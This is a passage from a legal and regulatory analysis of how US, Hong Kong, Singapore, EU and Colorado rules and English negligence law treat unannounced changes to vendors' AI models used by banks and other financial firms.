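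### The United States after SR 11-7

For 15 years, US banks worked from SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in 2011. It told banks to apply the same principles to vendor models as to their own, and to monitor vendor models using their own results. The PRA's expectations for vendor models are very similar.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new model risk guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents they withdrew at the same time, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and the OCC's examination booklet on model risk.

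The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains, these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance's definition of a model would fit them poorly anyway, because it covers methods that produce quantitative estimates, not text such as a complaint letter. The guidance also covers validation of vendors' products, so it is relevant when a vendor updates a conventional credit score, but not when the vendor's chatbot starts giving different answers.

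The boundary is awkward when a bank combines the two kinds of model. Suppose a language model extracts a small company's annual profit from its accounts, and a conventional scoring model uses that figure to estimate the risk of default. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the language model. Yet if a silent update makes the language model confuse profit with revenue, the score will be wrong. To check the scoring model's inputs properly, a validator will have to test the language model as well.

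Even where the guidance applies, the OCC says it sets no enforceable standards and that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also said they would soon ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned in July 2026.

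There is a case for the exclusion, since guidance designed for credit scores could push banks to produce validation reports with little useful information about a language model, and detailed instructions might be out of date within a year. But it leaves banks without an agreed benchmark for a technology they are already using. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the agencies have left bankers to sort out many of the concerns about AI themselves.

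A bank that uses the same hosted model in London and New York could therefore have to validate it under SS1/23 in London but have no equivalent guidance in New York. Testing only the London version would make little sense, because the New York office still has to follow consumer protection and fair lending laws, and a customer harmed by a bad decision can sue whether or not SR 26-2 covers the model.

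#### The 2023 guidance on third parties

The same three agencies issued joint guidance on third-party relationships in June 2023, and the OCC's April 2026 bulletin did not rescind it. The guidance does not exclude AI. It covers planning, due diligence, the contract, ongoing monitoring and termination, and states that using a third party doesn't reduce the bank's responsibility to operate safely and obey the law.

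The agencies suggest that a contract might require the third party to tell the bank about significant strategic or operational changes, such as a merger or a new subcontractor. A move to another company's model would fit that description fairly well, but a new safety classifier would fit it much less well. Neither this document nor the model risk guidance has the force of law, but this document is more useful to a US bank with a language model because it at least gives the bank a reason to ask how the vendor manages updates and to keep checking the service afterwards.

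### Supervisors that address AI directly

Hong Kong and Singapore have chosen to write guidance specifically for AI, though neither has created a simple duty to announce every model update.

#### Hong Kong

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), which licenses brokers, fund managers and investment advisers, published a circular on generative AI language models on 12 November 2024. It took effect immediately, although the SFC said it would be pragmatic about firms that needed time to comply. The circular applies to firms that use these models in their regulated activities, whether they built the model, bought it or downloaded an open-source version. It doesn't cover a bank's ordinary lending.

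The SFC's four principles cover senior management, model risk, cybersecurity and data, and third-party providers. A firm has to check a provider before choosing it, keep monitoring it and plan for an interruption. How much a firm has to do depends on the risk, and the SFC treats investment recommendations, advice and research for clients as high-risk.

For these uses, the SFC expects the firm to validate the model and keep reviewing its performance. A person should check the facts in the output before it reaches the client. The firm should also test whether small changes in the wording of a question produce different answers, and tell clients that they are dealing with AI and that its answers may be wrong.

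The human check is a useful defence against silent updates because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing that the model has changed. If the new version invents a fund's past returns, the reviewer has a chance to catch the mistake on the first day. A subtle shift in judgement, such as recommending risky funds more often, is harder to catch because each recommendation may look reasonable by itself. To detect it, the firm would have to compare recommendations from before and after the change.

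An update can also move a tool from one risk category to another. A chatbot that explains what a bond is may be a low-risk use. If a new version starts to suggest particular bonds, the firm is using AI to make recommendations, possibly without the validation and human review that the SFC expects. The firm could detect this change with a few test questions that invite the chatbot to give advice.

#### Singapore

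The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, consulted on AI risk guidelines from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms are accountable for AI they use to deliver services, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide.

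The draft guidelines on AI risk management from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) were fairly close to what a firm needs for a supplier's changes. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists third-party risk management, evaluation and testing, monitoring, and change management among the proposed controls for an AI system's life cycle. Bird & Bird's *Singapore* adds that MAS expected due diligence, contractual protections, contingency planning and ongoing oversight of third-party AI. The draft also called for an inventory of AI uses and an assessment of the risk each one carried.

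Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that firms should meet the expectations in Sections 3 and 4 of the guidelines from 7 October 2027 and those in Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the first date applies to oversight and risk management systems, and the second to life cycle controls and capabilities. The draft guidelines had proposed a single 12-month transition period. If the final version keeps testing and change management among the life cycle controls, firms will have two years to introduce the measures most useful against unannounced model changes.

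A sensible firm would start testing before a guideline on testing takes effect. Suppliers are changing their models now, and a bank in Singapore remains responsible for bad loan decisions in 2027 even if the guideline applies only from 2028. Waiting is easier to justify for a large group with hundreds of AI tools to record and assess than for a small insurer with one hosted claims tool.

Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that MAS also lets firms tailor their approach to their risks. Tan says MAS will consult in 2027 on what further guidance AI agents might need. A consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms had already helped produce a practical handbook with case studies, which MAS published in March 2026.

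### The regimes compared

No supervisor in this group requires an AI developer to notify every customer whenever a model's behaviour changes. DORA's contract terms come closest, but the notice duty depends on the service levels the firm has negotiated. SS1/23 is the strongest on repeated testing, though it covers only some banks and building societies. The US rules require the least for a language model. CRA describes international approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent, so a group that works in several countries may find it simpler to adopt the strictest testing standard everywhere.

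These documents differ in legal force. DORA is law. The PRA's supervisory statements set out expectations, but binding rules stand behind them, and the PRA used its outsourcing rules when it fined TSB's former chief information officer. MAS can consider how well a firm follows its guidelines when assessing the firm's risk, and the SFC can consider its circular when judging whether a firm is fit to keep its licence.

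| Regime | Is notice of a change required? | Must the firm retest? | What must it document? | Is the text binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: DORA | Yes, by contract, if a critical or important service might miss its agreed levels | Yes for its own changes; by inference for a supplier's | Changes, ICT contracts and exit plans | Yes |
| UK: SS2/21 | Expected in material outsourcing contracts, on similar terms | It must monitor the service; no model test specified | Outsourcing register, materiality assessments and exit plans | Expectations, with binding rules behind them |
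| UK: critical third parties | The provider must inform users of systemic services about risks; no specific duty on model behaviour | The provider tests its own changes; the firm's other duties continue | The firm's existing duties apply | Yes, on the designated provider |
| UK: SS1/23 | No | Yes, through monitoring and periodic revalidation | Model inventory, tier, validation findings and monitoring results | Expectations for the banks and firms in scope |
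| US: SR 26-2 | No | No for generative AI, which it excludes | Nothing specific for generative AI | No |
| US: 2023 third-party guidance | Suggested for significant operational changes | Ongoing monitoring suggested | Due diligence, risk assessments and monitoring | No |
| Hong Kong: SFC circular | No general duty to announce model updates | Yes for high-risk uses, with continuing review | Validation, testing and monitoring | Guidance that can affect a firm's licence |
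| Singapore: MAS guidelines | The 2025 draft expected contractual protections | The draft expected testing, monitoring and change management; life cycle controls apply by October 2028 | The draft expected an AI inventory and risk assessments | Guidelines that can affect MAS's view of a firm |

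## The EU AI Act and Colorado's AI law

The EU's AI Act and Colorado's AI law apply in every industry, unlike the outsourcing and model risk rules, which apply only to financial firms. The main duties under both laws depend on what a firm uses AI for. Both cover tools that choose job applicants or assess consumers for loans. A tool that only drafts complaint letters for staff to check will usually fall outside these duties, even though an unannounced update could still make the letters worse.

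Lawmakers changed both laws in 2026. Colorado's new duties start in January 2027, and the EU's duties for most high-risk systems start in December 2027.

### When the EU's high-risk duties start

Most of the AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. The high-risk uses in Annex III that matter most to a financial firm are recruitment and staff management, assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. The company that markets such a system under its own name is the "provider". If a bank buys a hiring tool, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the "deployer". The developer of the underlying language model has separate duties. The Act can also cover a bank outside the EU if people use the tool's output within the EU.

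The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both late. The amendment did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025.

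A high-risk system already on the market before the new date stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Suppose a bank starts using a hiring tool in 2026, and the vendor replaces the tool's model in 2028. If the replacement is a significant design change, the exemption ends and the bank's duties begin, possibly without the bank knowing. The amending law doesn't define a significant change or explain how it differs from a "substantial modification", the Act's term for a major change to a system already covered. A bank with an older tool should ask the vendor to promise written notice if the vendor believes the exemption has ended.

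### What a deployer must do

Article 26 lists the deployer's duties for a high-risk system:

- Take suitable technical and organisational measures to follow the provider's instructions for use.
- Assign human oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and support to do it.
- Ensure that any input data the deployer controls are relevant and sufficiently representative.
- Monitor the system on the basis of the instructions, and pass relevant information to the provider.
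- Suspend use, and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay, if there is reason to think that following the instructions may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk.
- Report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider and then to the authorities.
- Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as the deployer controls them.

An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and a deployer must tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them. Breaking Article 26 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller companies face the lower of the two.

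The duty to suspend is the most useful of these after an unannounced update, because it doesn't depend on knowing the cause. If a hiring tool starts to reject nearly every applicant over 50, the bank must stop using it even if the vendor says that nothing has changed.

The monitoring duty is weaker because it depends on the vendor's instructions, which may not require any check on whom the tool shortlists. Under Article 13, the instructions must describe any changes the vendor planned in advance, so the bank can at least find out whether the vendor intends to swap models. For banks and other regulated financial firms, following EU financial law on internal governance counts as meeting the monitoring duty, so the bank has to decide how often to test from its existing governance rules.

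The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short. If an update in January makes the tool unfair and a rejected applicant complains in September, a bank that kept logs only for the minimum period would no longer have those from January. Logs are meant to help identify substantial modifications, but the Act doesn't require a hiring tool's logs to record which version of the model produced each result.

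Under Article 27, lenders assessing individuals' credit and firms pricing life or health insurance must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using a high-risk system. They must update the assessment when they consider that part of it is out of date. A model change could make the section on likely harms out of date, but a firm that has not noticed the change will not know to update it.

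### What counts as a substantial modification

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. Providers of hiring tools do this themselves. A later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The provider must then carry out a new assessment.

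Much therefore depends on how broadly the provider wrote the first assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) calls that breadth a "strategic choice" because it determines who bears the burden of reassessment later. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a research body, with support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft.

Suppose a vendor's assessment allows it to install newer models on two conditions. The tool must agree with experienced recruiters on at least 90% of 1,000 test applications, and its shortlisting rates for equally qualified men and women must differ by no more than three percentage points. A new model agrees with the recruiters 94% of the time, but the gap in shortlisting rates grows from two points to six. The tool has become more accurate, yet the change is outside the planned limits and probably counts as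 a substantial modification.

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. It then takes on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment, technical documentation and a quality management system. Meeting these duties would be a large and expensive job for a bank that intended only to buy software.

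### What suppliers owe the vendor

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its AI models, tools or services. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendments added AI models to this rule by name and made breaches punishable by fines. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the consolidated text, shows that any voluntary template terms for these agreements must be free of charge.

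The rule doesn't mention notice of updates, but a vendor has a good argument for including it, because the vendor can't decide whether a change it doesn't know about is a substantial modification. The deployer is not a party to this agreement, so a bank that wants the same information needs its own contract with the vendor.

Under Article 53, the maker of a general-purpose model must also give documentation to companies that intend to build systems on it, covering things like the model's tasks, capabilities, limitations, architecture, input formats and training data. The maker has to keep the documentation up to date, but the article sets no deadline for revisions and doesn't require the maker to tell each vendor about them. Even accurate documentation may not help a vendor confirm which model it is using. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer for which outsiders could verify that the model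 being served was the one evaluated for safety.

### Three changes to a hiring tool

In the following examples, a vendor sells a high-risk hiring tool built on another company's language model. A bank uses the tool to rank applicants for branch jobs, and the high-risk duties already apply.

#### The base model changes

Schnurr considers a vendor that replaces the model underlying its tool with a newer version, significantly affecting the tool's accuracy. If the vendor planned for such upgrades and the new results stay within the planned limits, it can install the model without a new conformity assessment. If not, and the change affects compliance, the vendor has to reassess the tool before installing the model, and update the tool's documentation. The model's developer must give the vendor current documentation and whatever help their written agreement requires.

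The bank does not have to repeat the vendor's assessment, but it must keep following the instructions, monitor the results, and suspend the tool if it sees a risk to applicants' rights. If the vendor takes corrective action because it finds that the tool no longer meets the requirements, it must inform deployers. But the Act does not generally require the vendor to tell them about an upgrade it considers harmless.

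The position is less clear if the vendor calls the model through an alias and the developer moves that alias to a new model without warning. The vendor remains responsible for a tool that it didn't change and may not have retested. Read literally, Article 25 could even make the developer the provider of the hiring tool, because it covers any "third party" that makes a substantial modification. It would be strange to treat a developer as the provider of a product it has never heard of. Schnurr treats the relationship between changes to general-purpose models and the high-risk systems built on them as an open question. Until it is settled, a vendor of high-risk tools would be wise to pin its model to a fixed version.

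#### The vendor edits the system prompt

Suppose the vendor adds an instruction to prefer candidates with no gaps in their employment. The model's weights stay the same, but the tool may now rank people lower because they took time off to care for a child. Schnurr's examples of changes that can alter a system's risks include revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities. This edit adds no capability, but it could still affect compliance because it changes how the tool treats different groups.

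The vendor has to decide whether the edit is a substantial modification, using the change-management procedures required in its quality management system. Adding a line that asks for shorter summaries probably wouldn't count, though the vendor would need some test results to be sure. The model's developer doesn't have to do anything, because its model is unchanged. The bank's duties are the same as before, and it may again receive no notice.

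The Act sets no threshold for how much the results may change. For comparison, Schnurr cites the EU's general guide to product rules, which treats software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. When a change is substantial, the guide lets a manufacturer repeat only the tests that the change affects. Schnurr wants the EU's forthcoming guidelines to include examples of changes that do and don't count as substantial, perhaps with numerical limits where possible. An example about system prompts would be especially helpful, since a vendor might edit one several times a week.

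The bank can also change results by adjusting settings the vendor provides. Schnurr describes a personnel department that adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist. If the vendor's assessment covered those settings, the bank should remain a deployer. Going beyond them risks making the bank the provider, so it should get the permitted range in writing.

#### The deployer changes the purpose

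Schnurr's clearest example is a retailer that buys a tool to rank outside applicants and then uses it to evaluate its own staff for promotion. It feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. The vendor's assessment covered none of this. The retailer has probably made a substantial modification and become a provider, so it has to carry out its own conformity assessment before using the new version. The same would apply to the bank if it changed its tool in this way.

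The vendor would then stop being the provider of that system, but under the 2026 amendments it must still supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. A vendor can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That exception fits a general chatbot well, but not a hiring tool, which was high-risk from the start.

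Changing the purpose also makes the bank, rather than the vendor, responsible for judging whether the developer's later changes to the model, announced or not, are substantial modifications of the promotion tool. The bank will need a written agreement that entitles it to be told about such changes.

Smaller changes of purpose are harder to classify. Schnurr is unsure about a firm that extends the tool from entry-level jobs to every vacancy, and about personnel staff who use a general-purpose assistant to summarise applications but still rank the applicants themselves. If the staff built a tool that used the same model to rank applicants automatically, they would clearly be creating a high-risk system.

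A supplier's update could blur this line without any decision by the deployer. Schnurr imagines a general assistant that gains the ability to plan and use tools, and then starts to contribute to high-risk work by itself. He thinks Article 25 is poorly suited to this case because it assumes that somebody chose the new purpose. A bank can reduce the risk by denying the assistant access to applicant files.

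### Liability for defective updates

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer must compensate people for death, injury, property damage or loss of private data caused by a defective product, even if it was not careless. It can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market, but not if the defect comes from a software update within its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A company that hosts a model and changes it remotely will usually have that control. The directive mainly affects suppliers, because a bank that only uses a tool has not manufactured it. However, a firm that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others can be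 treated as its manufacturer. The directive does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination alone, so a rejected job applicant or borrower would normally have to rely on other laws.

### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's original AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, required deployers of high-risk AI to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. This duty did not cover other failures, so an unannounced update that made a lender's tool equally worse for everyone would not have violated it.

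A deployer that followed the act's detailed requirements would have been presumed to have used reasonable care, though the state's attorney general could still have tried to prove otherwise. To qualify, the deployer needed a risk management programme, an impact assessment at least once a year and an annual check for discrimination. It also had to notify consumers, explain adverse decisions, and let them correct data and appeal. Some deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessments if they used the system as its developer intended.

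Colorado's act defined an "intentional and substantial modification" as a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. The definition excluded changes that a system made through continued learning, if the deployer had planned for them in its first impact assessment and documented them. After such a modification became available, the deployer had 90 days to complete a new impact assessment.

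A careful firm could have missed this deadline without knowing it. Suppose a lender completed its assessment in January, and on 1 March its supplier deliberately changed the model without notice, creating a risk that the tool would favour younger applicants. The lender's 90 days would have ended on 30 May. If it had not discovered the change by then, it could have lost the presumption. To prove a violation, the attorney general would still have had to show a lack of reasonable care, and the lender's regular tests would have been its best evidence that it had taken such care.

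### How Colorado replaced it

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act before it took effect. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes failed attempts to amend the act in the 2025 session. The legislature later postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 while a lawsuit was pending. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May.

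The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* repeals and replaces the 2024 act on 1 January 2027. The old duties have therefore formally been in force since 30 June 2026, but deployers have faced little risk from them because of the court order and because the attorney general said he would not enforce them over the summer. State and federal discrimination and consumer credit laws still apply to deployers' decisions.

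The new law drops the main parts of the old one, including the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the requirement for impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a pending legal challenge by xAI could delay the new start date.

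#### Notice of material updates

From January, a developer must notify each deployer of "material updates" to technology that materially influences important decisions about consumers, including those on jobs, loans and insurance. An update is material if the developer knows, or reasonably should know, that it is likely to materially affect the results in a way relevant to the intended use. The definition explicitly covers model parameters, default settings and associated software. It would probably cover a vendor's cut to a loan tool's default effort, like the one made to Claude Code.

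This requirement comes closer to a ban on silent updates than anything in the EU's AI Act, but it has two weaknesses. The developer must give notice "within a reasonable time", which could be after the change, so a lender could lawfully receive notice three weeks after its approval rates changed. The developer may also rely on public release notes, provided it tells each deployer directly that they are available.

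The duty may also not reach the company that made the change. A component's maker is not a "developer" if someone builds the component into a decision tool without the maker's actual knowledge. This exception might cover a company that sells a general-purpose language model, but it would not cover the vendor of the loan tool. The vendor would then have to warn lenders about material updates, with no matching right under this law to hear about them from the model's maker. The vendor couldn't safely ignore updates it wasn't told about, because the definition includes those whose effects it reasonably should know about.

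#### What deployers must do from January 2027

A deployer must tell consumers before it uses the technology to influence a decision. If the outcome is adverse, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's part in it and explain how to ask for more information. That information includes the version number, if there is one and the developer has supplied it. Consumers can also ask to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have authority to override the result and must not simply default to the system's output.

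For at least three years after each decision, the deployer has to keep records that show compliance. The law gives version identifiers and changelogs as examples. A lender that can't name the version used on a given day may still comply if its vendor never supplied an identifier, but it will have trouble working out which applicants a bad update affected.

Colorado's AI law makes exceptions for some financial firms. Insurers subject to the state's separate rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business, and lenders can use their federal credit notices if those contain the required information. The law also excludes tools that only summarise, draft or route information for human review.

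Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, a firm normally gets 60 days to fix a violation that can be corrected, but it may not get that time if the violation was knowing or repeated. In discrimination cases under existing state law, courts must divide fault between developers and deployers, and a contract generally can't shift a company's liability for its own part in the discrimination. A vendor whose update made a loan tool discriminatory therefore couldn't rely on a standard clause to make the lender pay the vendor's share.

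### Listed duties or a general standard

| | EU AI Act | Colorado's 2024 act | Colorado's law from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What deployers must do | Follow a list of duties | Use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Give notices, keep records and offer human review |
| Who reassesses after a major change | The provider | The deployer, within 90 days | Nobody is specifically required to |
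| Notice of a supplier's update | No general duty to tell deployers | Developer updates a public statement within 90 days | Developer tells each deployer within a reasonable time |
| Legal benefit of compliance | No general presumption of reasonable care | A presumption of reasonable care | No defence to claims under other laws |

The EU's list is easier to turn into tasks. A bank can name the person who oversees its hiring tool, store the logs and decide who may switch the tool off. But a firm could do everything on the list and still test too rarely, because Article 26 sets no testing interval and relies heavily on the provider's instructions.

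Colorado's original standard could have required more of firms as testing improved. If a cheap test would have shown that a loan tool had started to treat older applicants differently, the attorney general could have argued that a reasonable lender would have run the test. The presumption made this uncertainty easier for firms to tolerate, but it also gave them a reason to focus on completing the annual paperwork.

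Combining the two approaches would handle silent updates better than either alone. The EU's duty to suspend a harmful system applies after a firm finds a fault, and Colorado's new notice rule should help some firms learn of changes sooner. Neither establishes how thoroughly a deployer must check its system when no notice arrives. The reasonable care standard in Colorado's 2024 act would have let the attorney general raise that question, at least about discrimination. Colorado has repealed that standard, but the new law preserves existing legal claims, so a court may still have to decide what reasonable care required.

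## Negligence: Air Canada's chatbot and the CrowdStrike update

When a borrower sues a lender for negligence or a badly performed contract over money lost because of an AI tool, the court will usually ask whether the lender took reasonable care. No court appears to have decided that question yet in a case where the supplier changed the model without notice. The nearest guidance comes from old cases about barges, lifts and an icy step; a small claim over Air Canada's chatbot; and an unfinished lawsuit over CrowdStrike's security update.

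The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice supports and the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs, published the final version of its legal statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, deals with harm that nobody caused deliberately. The statement doesn't bind any court, but Mishcon de Reya expects judges to consider it and find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

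### What a claimant has to prove

A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, which summarises the Taskforce's statement, lists the four elements of negligence:

1. The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care.
2. The defendant breached that duty by falling below the required standard of care.
3. The breach caused the claimant's loss.
4. The loss was sufficiently foreseeable.

Suppose a supplier updates the model behind a lender's chatbot overnight. The next day the chatbot tells a borrower that she can skip two payments without charge, although the lender has never offered this. She skips them and the lender charges her £240 in fees. The lender almost certainly owed her a duty of care, since it was answering its own customer about her own loan. The fees are an obvious result of a wrong answer about payments. The dispute would be over whether the lender had checked the chatbot properly, and whether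 better checks would have prevented her loss.

English negligence law protects people against harm to their health and property more readily than against purely financial loss. A claim for purely financial loss normally requires the defendant to have assumed responsibility towards the claimant. In the leading case, *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), a bank was not liable for a careless reference because it had given the reference "without responsibility". A lender that offers customers a chatbot has invited them to rely on it, but the company that trained the underlying model has no relationship with the borrower. The borrower may find it simpler to sue the lender for breach of contract, because the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a business to perform its services with reasonable care and skill.

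### How courts set the standard of care

A firm has to guard only against risks that a reasonable firm would have foreseen, but it doesn't have to predict the exact accident. Och's *Negligence & AI* explains that US courts often ask whether the defendant should have anticipated a general category of risk, such as invented answers or data drift, and taken proportionate steps against it. A lender could hardly have foreseen that its chatbot would invent a payment holiday, but it could have foreseen that a supplier's update might make the chatbot unreliable, particularly after OpenAI and Anthropic published their post-mortems.

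Knowing that a risk is foreseeable doesn't settle how much the firm should spend on preventing it. The best-known answer comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a US appeal court case about a barge in New York harbour. A tug's crew carelessly adjusted the barge's mooring lines. The barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, so nobody noticed the leak. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat.

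Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the resulting loss (L). An owner is careless if it omits a precaution when B is less than P × L. Hand thought it fair to expect an attendant on board the barge during working hours, and the court reduced what the barge's owner could recover.

The case is a close analogy for silent updates. The barge's owner didn't cause the accident, just as a lender doesn't cause its supplier's update. The owner's mistake was having nobody on board to notice the damage in time to limit it.

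Hand had dealt with industry custom fifteen years earlier in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs without working radios towed coal barges into a gale off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. Other tugs had heard the forecast by radio and taken shelter. Most of the industry did not supply radios, but Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. A court can treat common practice as evidence of what is reasonable, but it makes the final decision itself.

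A lender therefore couldn't settle the matter by showing that many others also fail to monitor their AI tools. Only around half of the UK firms that completed the 2026 survey reported ongoing monitoring. A court might infer that monitoring is difficult, or that it is feasible because around half of the firms do it. The second conclusion is more likely because the automatic checks described earlier are cheap.

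### Weighing the cost of monitoring against the loss

Suppose monitoring a chatbot would cost a lender £20,000 a year, nearly all of it staff time. Without monitoring, there is a 5% chance each year that an unnoticed change will cause losses of £2 million. Monitoring cuts that chance to 1%, which reduces the expected annual loss from £100,000 to £20,000. Because this £80,000 saving is four times the cost of monitoring, a lender that does not monitor looks careless.

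If the possible loss is only £100,000, the same reduction in risk saves £4,000 a year, so the monitoring isn't worth £20,000. The lender should still look for a cheaper check. An employee who reads 20 answers a week at three minutes each spends about 52 hours a year, which costs £1,300 at £25 an hour. If that cuts the risk from 5% to 3%, it saves £2,000. With the original reduction in risk, the £20,000 system pays for itself once the possible loss exceeds £500,000.

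The comparison applies to each extra precaution separately. If the lender with £2 million at stake already has the £20,000 system, a second system might cut the remaining risk from 1% to 0.5%, saving another £10,000 a year. If the second system cost £30,000, the lender could reasonably leave it out, even though the two systems together would still save more than they cost.

#### What the formula leaves out

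The probabilities are guesses, because nobody has measured how often a silent update causes a £2 million loss at a lender, and the answer can depend entirely on the guess. If monitoring cut the risk from 5% to only 4.5%, it would save £10,000, half its cost. In a lawsuit, each side would choose figures that suited it. A lender that wrote down its estimate and reasons before the fault would be more convincing than one whose expert produced them afterwards.

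The lender must also count other people's losses. Of the £2 million, perhaps £1.9 million would fall on borrowers and £100,000 on the lender. A finance director who counted only the lender's share would reject the monitoring, but negligence law exists largely to protect the borrowers left out of that calculation.

A total in pounds can also hide how serious the harm is. The formula treats a loss of £20 each for 100,000 customers, which would be a nuisance, the same as a loss of £200,000 each for ten families, who could lose their homes. English courts consider how serious the harm would be to the person affected. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951), the court held that an employer should have given goggles to a mechanic who had only one good eye, because an injury to that eye would leave him blind. A lender should probably check a tool more carefully if it knows the tool deals with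 people in financial distress than if the tool answers questions about branch opening hours.

English judges weigh similar factors but rarely put numbers on them. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1967), a ship's engineer let oil spill into Sydney Harbour, and it later caught fire. The risk of fire was small, but stopping the spill would have been easy and would have saved the owner oil. The court held that a reasonable person ignores a small risk only for a good reason, such as the expense of removing it. Under that approach, a firm that can run a useful check for almost no money needs a better reason for skipping it than the low probability of harm.

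Cost also doesn't excuse breaking a specific rule. If the law requires a paragraph in every complaint letter, a lender has to include it even if checking the letters would cost more than the customers are likely to lose.

### Professional practice and reliance on contractors

English courts defer more to professional practice. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have accepted the same practice. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added that the practice must have a logical basis. A mortgage adviser who uses an AI tool could rely on this rule if competent advisers use and check such tools in the same way. But if they all rely on a supplier's promise that updates are minor, a court might find that practice illogical once such promises have proved wrong.

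Businesses that aren't exercising a professional skill get less protection. Under *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), an employer may follow a recognised practice unless common sense or newer knowledge shows it to be clearly bad, and must keep reasonably up to date where knowledge is developing. The case was about industrial cancer, but a court could easily apply the same reasoning to a firm whose annual test of an AI tool seemed adequate in 2024.

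The Taskforce expects courts to look at industry guidance, expert evidence, the choice of model and how the defendant tested it. According to A&O Shearman, it thinks a professional who does no proper due diligence on an AI system is likely to be in breach, especially if the system is new or its provider untested. It takes a similar view of professionals who fail to oversee the system's outputs. In some circumstances a professional might even be negligent for not using AI. The Taskforce's example is a radiologist who misses a cancer that an AI system could have detected, so the point hardly applies to a lender that stops using a letter-writing tool and has staff write the letters.

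#### The lift and the icy step

A firm can sometimes defend itself by showing that it hired a competent contractor. In *Haseldine v Daw* (1941), a visitor was injured when a lift fell in a block of flats. The landlord had employed specialist engineers to maintain the lift, and the court held that he could leave such technical work to them. The engineers were liable for a careless repair.

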